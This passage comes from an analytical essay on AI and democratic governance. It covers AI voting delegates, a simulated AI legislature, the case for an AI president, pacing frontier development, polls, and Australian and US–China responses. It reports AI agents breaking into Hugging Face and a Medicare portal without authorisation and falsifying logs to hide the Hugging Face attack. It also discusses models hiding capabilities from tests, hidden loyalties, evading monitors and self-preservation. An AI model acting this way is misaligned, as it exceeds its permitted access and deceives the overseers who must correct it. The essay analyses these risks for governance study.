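Finally, the delegate reports back and its owner can override it. Lavi would let owners decide how much freedom to give their delegates and when to step in. But at two minutes per vote, checking 1,000 votes takes more than 33 hours. Checking 20 at random takes 40 minutes, and if 5 per cent of the votes are wrong, there is a 36 per cent chance that the 20 include no mistakes. A delegate could instead flag the votes it is least sure of, but it would not flag a mistake it was confident about. Overrides also make bargaining harder. If the first owner in the example cancels her delegate's vote for the library after the bus route has passed, the other side has kept its part of the deal and gets nothing in return.

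### Fifty wrong votes in a thousand

A delegate that votes correctly 95 per cent of the time will make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 votes. The harm from these mistakes depends on whether other people's delegates make the same ones.

Suppose a million citizens have delegates, and 52 per cent of them support each of 1,000 bills. If the mistakes are scattered at random, 5 per cent of supporters' delegates vote no and 5 per cent of opponents' delegates vote yes. The recorded support is

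0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.518

or 51.8 per cent. The mistakes nearly cancel out, and all 1,000 bills pass, as the majority wants.

Now suppose all the delegates run on the same model and misread the same 50 bills. Each is still right 95 per cent of the time, but every vote on those 50 bills is reversed, so recorded support is 48 per cent and the majority loses all 50. A bill can also fail when the error affects only some delegates. If 5 per cent of citizens have delegates that vote no when their owners want yes, and there are no other mistakes, support falls to 47 per cent.

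People could also deliberately cause shared errors like the Japanese voting advice. The essay's author found that AI could reproduce professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but that small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped them. A lobbyist could therefore test thousands of wordings on a copy of the delegates' model and submit one that worked. Delegates may also change over time. In another of the author's experiments, agents given repetitive, grinding work more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Using models from several companies would only partly reduce the chance of shared errors, because those models learn from much of the same text.

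Today's agents also belong to the companies that run them. The author asks what would happen if a citizen told her delegate to file a complaint against its developer. The essay calls for a legal duty of loyalty to the user, backed by technology that makes violations detectable, and for trials in settings where failure would do little harm, such as school board meetings. JPMorgan is already building a system for a higher-stakes setting, voting on behalf of $7 trillion in client assets.

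Lavi thinks people may need less political privacy once power is widely spread. This is unconvincing, because an employer or a violent husband can punish someone for her vote in any political system, and a delegate would hold a much fuller record of her opinions than a ballot paper does. Lavi is more worried about who would introduce the scheme, since leaders would have to build it and then give up their power. The paper's only answer is a version of Pascal's wager, that a scheme nobody develops will never be used. That is a fair reason to research the scheme, but not to rely on it. The proposal also assumes that somebody has already solved AI's problems with errors, bias and safety.

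### A simulated legislature

If AI delegates make laws together, the rules they work under matter. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) tested this with a simulated state of 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a journalist and a mediator. The agents had fictional traumas, fears and hidden agendas. Over ten legislative sessions they faced a 40 per cent budget shortfall and later a water shortage, with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

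The design included two voting systems, two constitutions and two kinds of debate. The minimal constitution had basic, weakly enforced rules. The alternative put principles, such as including minorities and giving priority to public welfare, into the instructions of the legislators and the executive. Debate was either free or led by an AI mediator. Software measured power-seeking by scanning the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for language such as proposals to ban the opposition or bypass the legislature, and weighting each example by severity.

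| Average result | Minimal rules, free debate | Principles, free debate | Principles, AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizens' welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Adding principles halved the power-seeking score, and adding the mediator halved it again. But the score mostly measures what agents said, and the principles were instructions to those same agents. A language model told to include minorities will naturally write fewer speeches about banning them. It might still act against that instruction, as human politicians can swear to uphold a constitution and then ignore it. All three reported combinations used first-past-the-post elections, so the results show nothing about proportional representation.

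Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran few repetitions and that their measure could miss subtle manipulation. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. The experiment is useful evidence that instructions and procedure change how groups of AI agents behave, and engineers who build AI delegates should test both. It is very weak evidence about real states, where people have interests beyond any assigned role and can lose their jobs, money or freedom.

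### The case for an AI president

Alexander goes further and asks why an AI should not hold office. He argues that the state exists to provide services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. He says people would accept robot refuse collectors if they were safer and cleaner than human ones, and that a president is supposed to be a public servant too. He imagines a constitutional amendment that lets a future version of Claude run in 2028 against four well-known politicians. In this scenario, Claude cannot lie, has no selfish motives, consults people who know more than it does and agrees with the voter more than any of its rivals do. He asks whether the voter would really choose a worse candidate because the better one is an AI.

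This is a good argument against rejecting AI rulers simply because they are not human. Alexander also has a point that bad government kills people, so keeping human politicians has risks too. But voters can see whether someone has collected the rubbish, whereas they often disagree about whether a president has done well, and it may take years to find out. They would also have to decide whether the AI candidate really had the virtues Alexander assumes it has. The campaign would not settle this, since AI is already more persuasive than elite human debaters.

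The issue became a public quarrel in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei, their chief executive, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. He said that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. That case does not fully apply to Alexander's president, which would have to win an election and could lose the next one. It is less clear whether voters could still judge and remove a ruler far more capable than they are.

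### Legitimacy when the ruler is far more able

In an April 2026 paper, Rost considers an AI much more capable than any person or institution, but with limited powers, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job, then assesses the AI against six conditions that democracies normally expect unelected bodies to meet.

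| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The AI can explain itself and face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
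| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government survives if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

Most of these checks work on existing institutions because the overseers are roughly as capable as the people they oversee. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but its governor must answer questions from legislators, who have their own economists, and politicians can eventually appoint someone else. If one check is weak, another can make up for it. Citizens could not follow a vastly superior AI's reasons, evaluate its performance or contest its decisions, and all three checks would fail because the AI was so much more capable than they were. Adding more checks that rely on the same human judgement would therefore help very little.

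Alexander could reply that people need only judge the AI by its results, as patients do with a doctor whose science they can't follow. Rost takes this reply seriously, but points out that the AI could influence the measures people use to judge it, and that only the AI might understand whether those measures still captured what people cared about. Superior knowledge also does not create a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of assuming it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

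One objection to Rost's test is that it is circular, because it applies standards from democratic theory to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This shows that not everything fails them, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed. The verdict is less severe if the AI's reasoning is merely hidden rather than beyond human understanding, because better tools might then reveal it. It also applies less to an AI only slightly better than a good minister, though there would then be less reason to replace the minister.

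### Forgetting how to run a democracy

Schneier's objection would hold even if the AI governed well. He does not mind if people forget how to drive, but he does not want them to forget how to run a democracy. He says any AI system should engage people in the process, not replace them. The ability to override an AI president is of little use if nobody remembers how to draft a budget or negotiate a coalition. A reader commenting on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* makes the same point about institutions, arguing that leaving them standing is probably not enough because the larger risk is atrophy.

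Defenders of AI delegates can fairly reply that most citizens get little practice at governing now, since they vote every few years and leave the rest to politicians. A delegate that asked its owner a few difficult questions each week, and gave her the best arguments on both sides, might teach her more about government than elections do. But each question takes time, and an owner who is happy with her delegate will be tempted to let it stop asking.

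Governments face the same temptation to give AI systems more power. Rost describes how an AI's powers could gradually outgrow its original mandate. Legislators who see it do well in one field may vote to give it another. In a crisis it may act without authority and win approval afterwards because it acted effectively. It also has a reason to extend its reach because many problems cross the boundaries of any mandate. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition adds to the pressure. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive writing in his own name, warns in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* that people could lose control of the economy as a result of competition. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry expect this outcome because they think it inevitable, not because they agree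 it is good. A majority could support each transfer of power, even if only afterwards, without voters ever having chosen the final result.

### How much speed people can have without trust

People can limit these dangers by checking the AI's decisions, but checking takes time. Suppose they review a share h of all decisions, and each review takes as long as making the decision themselves. Even if the AI works instantly, government can then be at most 1/h times as fast as before. Reviewing every decision therefore gains no speed. Government can be up to ten times as fast if people review one decision in ten, but the other nine then take effect without any human check.

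Some work avoids this trade-off because checking it is much quicker than doing it. Finding a loophole in a law may take months while confirming it takes an hour, so AI can speed up the search without anyone having to trust it. Decisions about what the law should be are harder to check. To judge whether a bargain was fair, a person has to understand what each side wanted and what it gave up, which is most of the original work.

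A government that wants to match the speed of AI therefore has to leave most such decisions unchecked, which is safe only if the AI is trustworthy. Good behaviour at school board meetings would be some evidence of trustworthiness, but a model with a hidden loyalty could behave perfectly until an important vote. Lavi and Rost both assume away the worst of this problem. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but a defence against misaligned or secretly loyal AI can't assume that the problem it is meant to solve has already been solved.

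Citizens would also have little say over their delegates' initial values. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei suggested in February 2026 that representative governments could contribute to the constitution that shapes Claude's behaviour, but said he would not do this today because legislatures are too slow. If so, the slow legislature that led a country to adopt AI delegates would also be the reason a company had written those delegates' basic principles.

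## Slowing AI development to give institutions time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei criticised government for being slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Three months later, he also proposed slowing AI down. This is pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging AI development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. In the lag formula, it has the same effect as speeding up institutions. Pacing is not a democratic reform, because it changes the technology rather than how citizens make decisions. But a democracy can choose it, and some reforms may come too late without it.

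### Ways to slow AI, and how to check them

A pause stops a specified activity, such as training models more capable than today's, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Inspectors have to establish that no developer is training such a model anywhere. Large training runs are hard to hide from someone inside the data centre, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need access to company records and staff.

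A capability threshold stops development only when a model can do something dangerous. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. This lets harmless work continue, but testers need access to unreleased models, tests that every company accepts, and some assurance that a model is not hiding what it can do. That assurance is hard to get when models can recognise that they are being tested.

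A limit on computing power caps the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, which is roughly

number of chips × calculations per second × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. A cap on training calculations is the easiest limit to measure because inspectors can count chips and read meters, though they must also check that a company has not split one training run between several sites. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half as many calculations, the cap must fall by half to have the same effect, and it must keep falling as methods improve.

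In a staged release, the developer finishes the model but widens access gradually, perhaps starting with people who defend computer networks. Outsiders can see when a model goes on public sale, but not whether the company is already using it to build the next one, which is the use most likely to speed up AI development.

### The letter and the essays

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter argues that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

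The signatories of the open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thinks this is one reason so many people could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports wide disagreement among them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but much weaker evidence for any particular remedy. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

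In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

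Under his plan, companies would first give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. He wants government support for this because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, as they can from today's models. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much alignment research they would get done in that time. He wants the time mainly for alignment, and mentions public deliberation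 only as a further benefit.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump did not rule out guardrails, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that under OpenAI's plan, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much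 more capable model to develop its successor.

A fixed wait becomes more restrictive as research speeds up. If a company must wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, it can complete at most about four rounds of improvement a year, however fast the AI works. The wait would lengthen a year-long round by a quarter at most, but it would make a 30-day round four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could still use its older models in the meantime.

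In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

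Diario TI points out that the plan relies on agreement between companies and doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could be one of several warning signs, but would be a poor basis for a legal limit by itself.

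### What companies did when they held back

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June. It then postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before new frontier models could help improve later ones.

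These decisions show that a company can slow down without collapsing. They are much weaker evidence that companies would follow a lasting rule, because each company chose a delay it could withstand and decided when to end it. A law would have to bind a company even when slowing down meant losing its lead, or when its managers were convinced that the danger had passed.

The delays are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait, and what counts as research that makes models more capable. It still released new products in September and November. The post concedes that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus,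 where a false statement would have legal consequences.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to them. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Until someone can check this, even a company willing to slow down alongside its rivals has a reason to keep going.

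### Five polls and what they asked

Most Americans favour some kind of slowdown, although the size of the majority depends on the question. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster, date and sample | What it asked | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
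| CBS News/YouGov, September, 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow developing powerful AI until their safety can be evaluated? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
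| The Economist/YouGov, October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet their results differ by 22 points, far more than the margins of error can explain. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to slow down and a point at which development could resume, while CBS gave neither. Support for stopping altogether was 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 per cent in the CBS poll. The other three polls asked only for an opinion about AI's speed, and people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to intervene. The Fox question was about the use of AI, which a limit on training might not affect for years. None of the five questions mentioned China or the medical advances that a delay might postpone.

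### Why the majority did not get its way

The party figures complicate the obvious explanation that politicians ignored the public. Republicans controlled Congress throughout 2026. Most Republican voters thought AI was moving too fast, yet only 41 per cent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Republican politicians who opposed a slowdown therefore agreed with most of their own voters on the question closest to policy.

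The public's wish was also vague. "Slow down" could mean a ban, a waiting period or a tax on chips, and a legislature has to pick one. Some House Democrats asked the speaker in September to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas belonged in a bill, or on whether a federal law should override state ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

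The president's veto is another obstacle. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

This gives reformers a reasonable but limited argument. A citizens' assembly could turn a general wish to slow down into a specific proposal, drawbacks included, removing one excuse for inaction. It would do nothing about the veto, which could also block any reform that requires a federal law. Ordinary elections replaced the majority in Congress within weeks of the autumn polls, but it is too early to tell whether that is enough, because the new Congress has not yet had a chance to act.

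### Deciding whether to build it at all

Most of these proposals assume that companies will keep building more powerful AI, and differ only on the speed and the precautions. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal question this assumption in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), a proposal from Harvard's Ash Center. They argue that in a democracy the people should be the ones to make choices that would transform everyone's lives, and that a company's board cannot adequately represent them.

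Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public to comment on a model's principles still decides which questions to ask, and the billions its investors have put in will influence which answers it can accept. If the public chose to develop AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a publicly funded developer working alongside the private ones.

They also argue that AGI could end democracy even if it did exactly what people asked, through the same gradual handover of powers that Rost describes. Technical controls would not prevent this, because people who supervise automated systems tend to fail when they are most needed. So approving only the guardrails would leave out the decision with the largest consequences.

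Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can decline to develop a technology. The precedent is imperfect because cloning promised neither enormous profits nor military power. It is also obvious whether somebody has cloned a person, whereas AI improves in steps and no single model marks the start of AGI. A public vote would therefore need a concrete question, such as whether to bar developers from passing a given capability threshold without the legislature's consent. A vote would make the decision legitimate, but voters might still approve something dangerous, and companies could use persuasive AI to influence them.

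Altman now says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Yet OpenAI's plan gives governments no specific role in that decision. This is the gap between inputs and control that Lazar and Pascal described. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer to their position. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Elected representatives would then make the decision, although later voters who disagreed with a permanent ban would have to get it repealed.

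### What a year or two could buy

Suppose, for illustration, that AI will reach a critical level of capability in 12 months if nobody slows it. Developers would have to progress at half speed to gain an extra year, and at a third of full speed to gain two. Gaining one year through six-week delays would take about nine of them, each applying to every leading developer.

The next table shows which reforms would be ready in time. The durations are rough estimates based on experience in Taiwan, the American states and the EU, and on the earlier breakdown of delays.

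| Reform | Rough time needed | Ready without pacing (12 months) | Ready with one extra year | Ready with two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly on AI, with an official response | 6 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State law on reporting and transparency | 18 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federal testing law with a working agency | 30 months | No | No | Yes |
| Comprehensive law like the EU's AI Act | 64 months | No | No | No |
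| Citizens' fund as large as Australia's pension savings | Decades | No | No | No |

Slowing AI development helps most with reforms that would otherwise arrive slightly too late. Here, a one-year delay gives a state law time to take effect, and a two-year delay gives a federal agency time to start work. An assembly does not need the delay, and two years is far too short to build up a large citizens' fund from contributions.

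It is harder to estimate how long a constitutional amendment would take. The American states ratified the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18 in about three months in 1971, because hardly anyone opposed it. An amendment restricting the president's command of military AI would probably meet much more resistance.

Someone would also have to start work on the reforms as soon as the extra time began. Vetoes lasting until January 2029 would use up both extra years. Even so, slowing AI development would give citizens longer to demand reforms while they still have economic leverage.

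### Rivals, idle time and new powers

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that rivals will carry on. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stopped for a year could expect to fall behind. A law that binds them all would remove this problem within the United States, but it wouldn't cover foreign developers. Amodei and thezvi both think that the United States has room for some delay, especially if it restricts chip exports, but the delay can only be about as long as the country's lead. Any longer delay would depend on agreements with China.

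Institutions can also fail to use the time a delay gives them. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns to halt all frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws. But Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI in the more than three years since an open letter first called for a pause in March 2023. More time might simply remove the urgency. Supporters can reply that the public and the companies were less alarmed in 2023, and that safety researchers can learn far more from current models.

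A better answer is to end the pause only when the required work is finished. The Sanders and Casar bill would keep its pause in place until federal safety regulations exist, and The Business Times article proposes a pause until Congress has settled who is liable for harm caused by AI. As with Kornbluh's default rules, AI companies would then want the regulator to finish quickly. But people who want AI stopped for good would have a reason to obstruct the regulator.

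Slowing AI development can also concentrate power. An agency that can forbid a training run could spare a president's allies and punish his critics. A cap on computing power can protect today's leading AI companies from newcomers, and OpenAI argues that competition helps to prevent concentrations of power. A staged release gives the company's staff, and perhaps a few officials, months of exclusive access to a stronger model, which could make a coup easier.

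Careful drafting can reduce these dangers. The same limits could apply to models that companies use internally, several independent bodies could do the testing, and courts could review every refusal. Stopping a model before training finishes is safer in this respect than only keeping it off the market, because nobody gets to use the model. Even without a slowdown, a few companies may soon have far more powerful AI than everyone else, before a legislature has appointed anyone to inspect it.

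## Dangers that reform within one democracy does not remove

A legislature that appoints inspectors in time can order AI companies to build only safe models. But engineers still have to know how to build them, and the order binds only companies under its jurisdiction. Misaligned AI, hostile states and small groups with weapons of mass harm are therefore the hardest tests of the enabling claim, which is that a reformed democracy would reliably adopt whatever other defences it needed.

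### Agents that went where nobody sent them

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide it. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files, apparently without any personal data, and that this was one of at least four such intrusions into Australian government sites.

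The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, compares the underlying problem to writing a contract. Nobody can spell out every expectation in advance, so a capable contractor may obey the letter of the contract and violate its spirit. The Medicare agent pursued a legitimate task by means that nobody had approved. Bengio fears worse from more capable systems, because goals such as self-preservation help achieve almost any other goal, and an AI that acquired one would resist being switched off. The 2026 incidents show that a company can want its agents to stay within limits and fail to keep them there, though they are not evidence that any AI has tried to seize power. A parliament that wanted the same limits would not have changed how the agents behaved.

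Reform could have changed how soon people found out about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion after reviewing past training and test runs | 54 |
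| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

No one at OpenAI knew what had happened for the first 54 days of the 92-day delay. A law requiring a report within two days of discovery would have cut the time between OpenAI's discovery and its email from 29 days to two, and the total delay to 65 days, but it would not have shortened those first 54 days. Services Australia did not know until the email arrived, even though the portal was its own.

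Detection depends partly on technology. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models live during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion. But an alarm can miss behaviour its designers did not foresee, and agents that falsify logs, as those at Hugging Face did, may defeat monitoring altogether.

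### What the law can add

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. The review recommends only that officials consider requiring companies to tell the government immediately when a model goes rogue, and it sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* overstates the change by reporting that companies would have to make these reports.

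Australia is also considering, among other measures, independent assessments of models and safety controls throughout development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government plans a new regulator and may make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose a breach. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

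A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Australia may reduce this incentive by giving some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A duty to monitor would address the problem more directly.

The power to stop a release would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the agent was internal. It also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, so the law would have to cover training and internal use as well. OpenAI is also an American company. Australia can bar it from selling there but cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. However well Australians reformed their democracy, they would still depend on American law or the company's goodwill to learn what its agents had done.

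Even a regulator with all these powers would approve dangerous models if its tests missed them. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those and passes every safe model. If the regulator blocks every model that fails, about one approved model in 46 is dangerous. After 30 approvals, the chance that at least one of them was dangerous is about 48 per cent. If research raised the catch rate to 95 per cent, that chance would fall to about 15 per cent, but a government that funds the research cannot guarantee that it will succeed.

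A democracy could instead ban such models. A ban does not require a reliable test of a model's aims, but it leaves countries without one free to build the next model.

### Two states and one race

A table of payoffs shows why that country might go ahead. Suppose a democracy and its rival each choose whether to pace AI development or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and the democracy's payoff comes first in each pair.

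| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Democracy races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival paces, the democracy gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the democracy gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. The rival faces the same choice, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had paced. Better elections or assemblies in one country would not change the other's numbers.

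The result depends on how dangerous the two governments think racing is. Suppose they come to believe that a race will probably end in a loss of control that would hurt the winner too. Pacing together is then worth 4 to each, racing alone is worth 3, and the other numbers stay the same. Each government now prefers to pace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pace. Evidence of danger that both sides accept, and ways for each to check what the other is doing, can therefore matter more than how either country is governed.

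Danger alone may not deter a democracy from developing a technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the Manhattan Project scientists' worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations ruled this out. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent risk of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. He thinks the project's leaders, who worked for an elected government, might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first.

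Another reason for a democracy to worry about losing the race is Bengio's argument that authoritarian regimes are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. He reasons that nobody checks a dictator's mistaken convictions and that such regimes put their own power first. This is plausible, though he supports it with theory rather than a record of decisions about AI. The argument also makes the race harder to stop, because a government that accepts it will feel justified in hurrying.

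### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the presidents of the two leading AI powers, Trump and Xi, agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no start date for the channel, and that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

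In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that future talks could also cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to small groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role.

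Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. It is unclear whether they settled anything there or whether the channel is working yet. The aims Bessent described beforehand would not limit what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

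An incident channel is still worth having. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital by accident, a quick explanation through the channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel makes a disaster less likely while both sides race, but it doesn't give either side a reason to stop racing.

An international agreement to share warnings also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. If reporting had been as slow as in the Medicare case, Washington would have warned Beijing about three months late. One democracy can adopt a reporting law alone, and this would make an international agreement more useful, but China would need an equivalent law, and Americans have no say in whether it adopts one.

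### A world assembly with a censored broadcast

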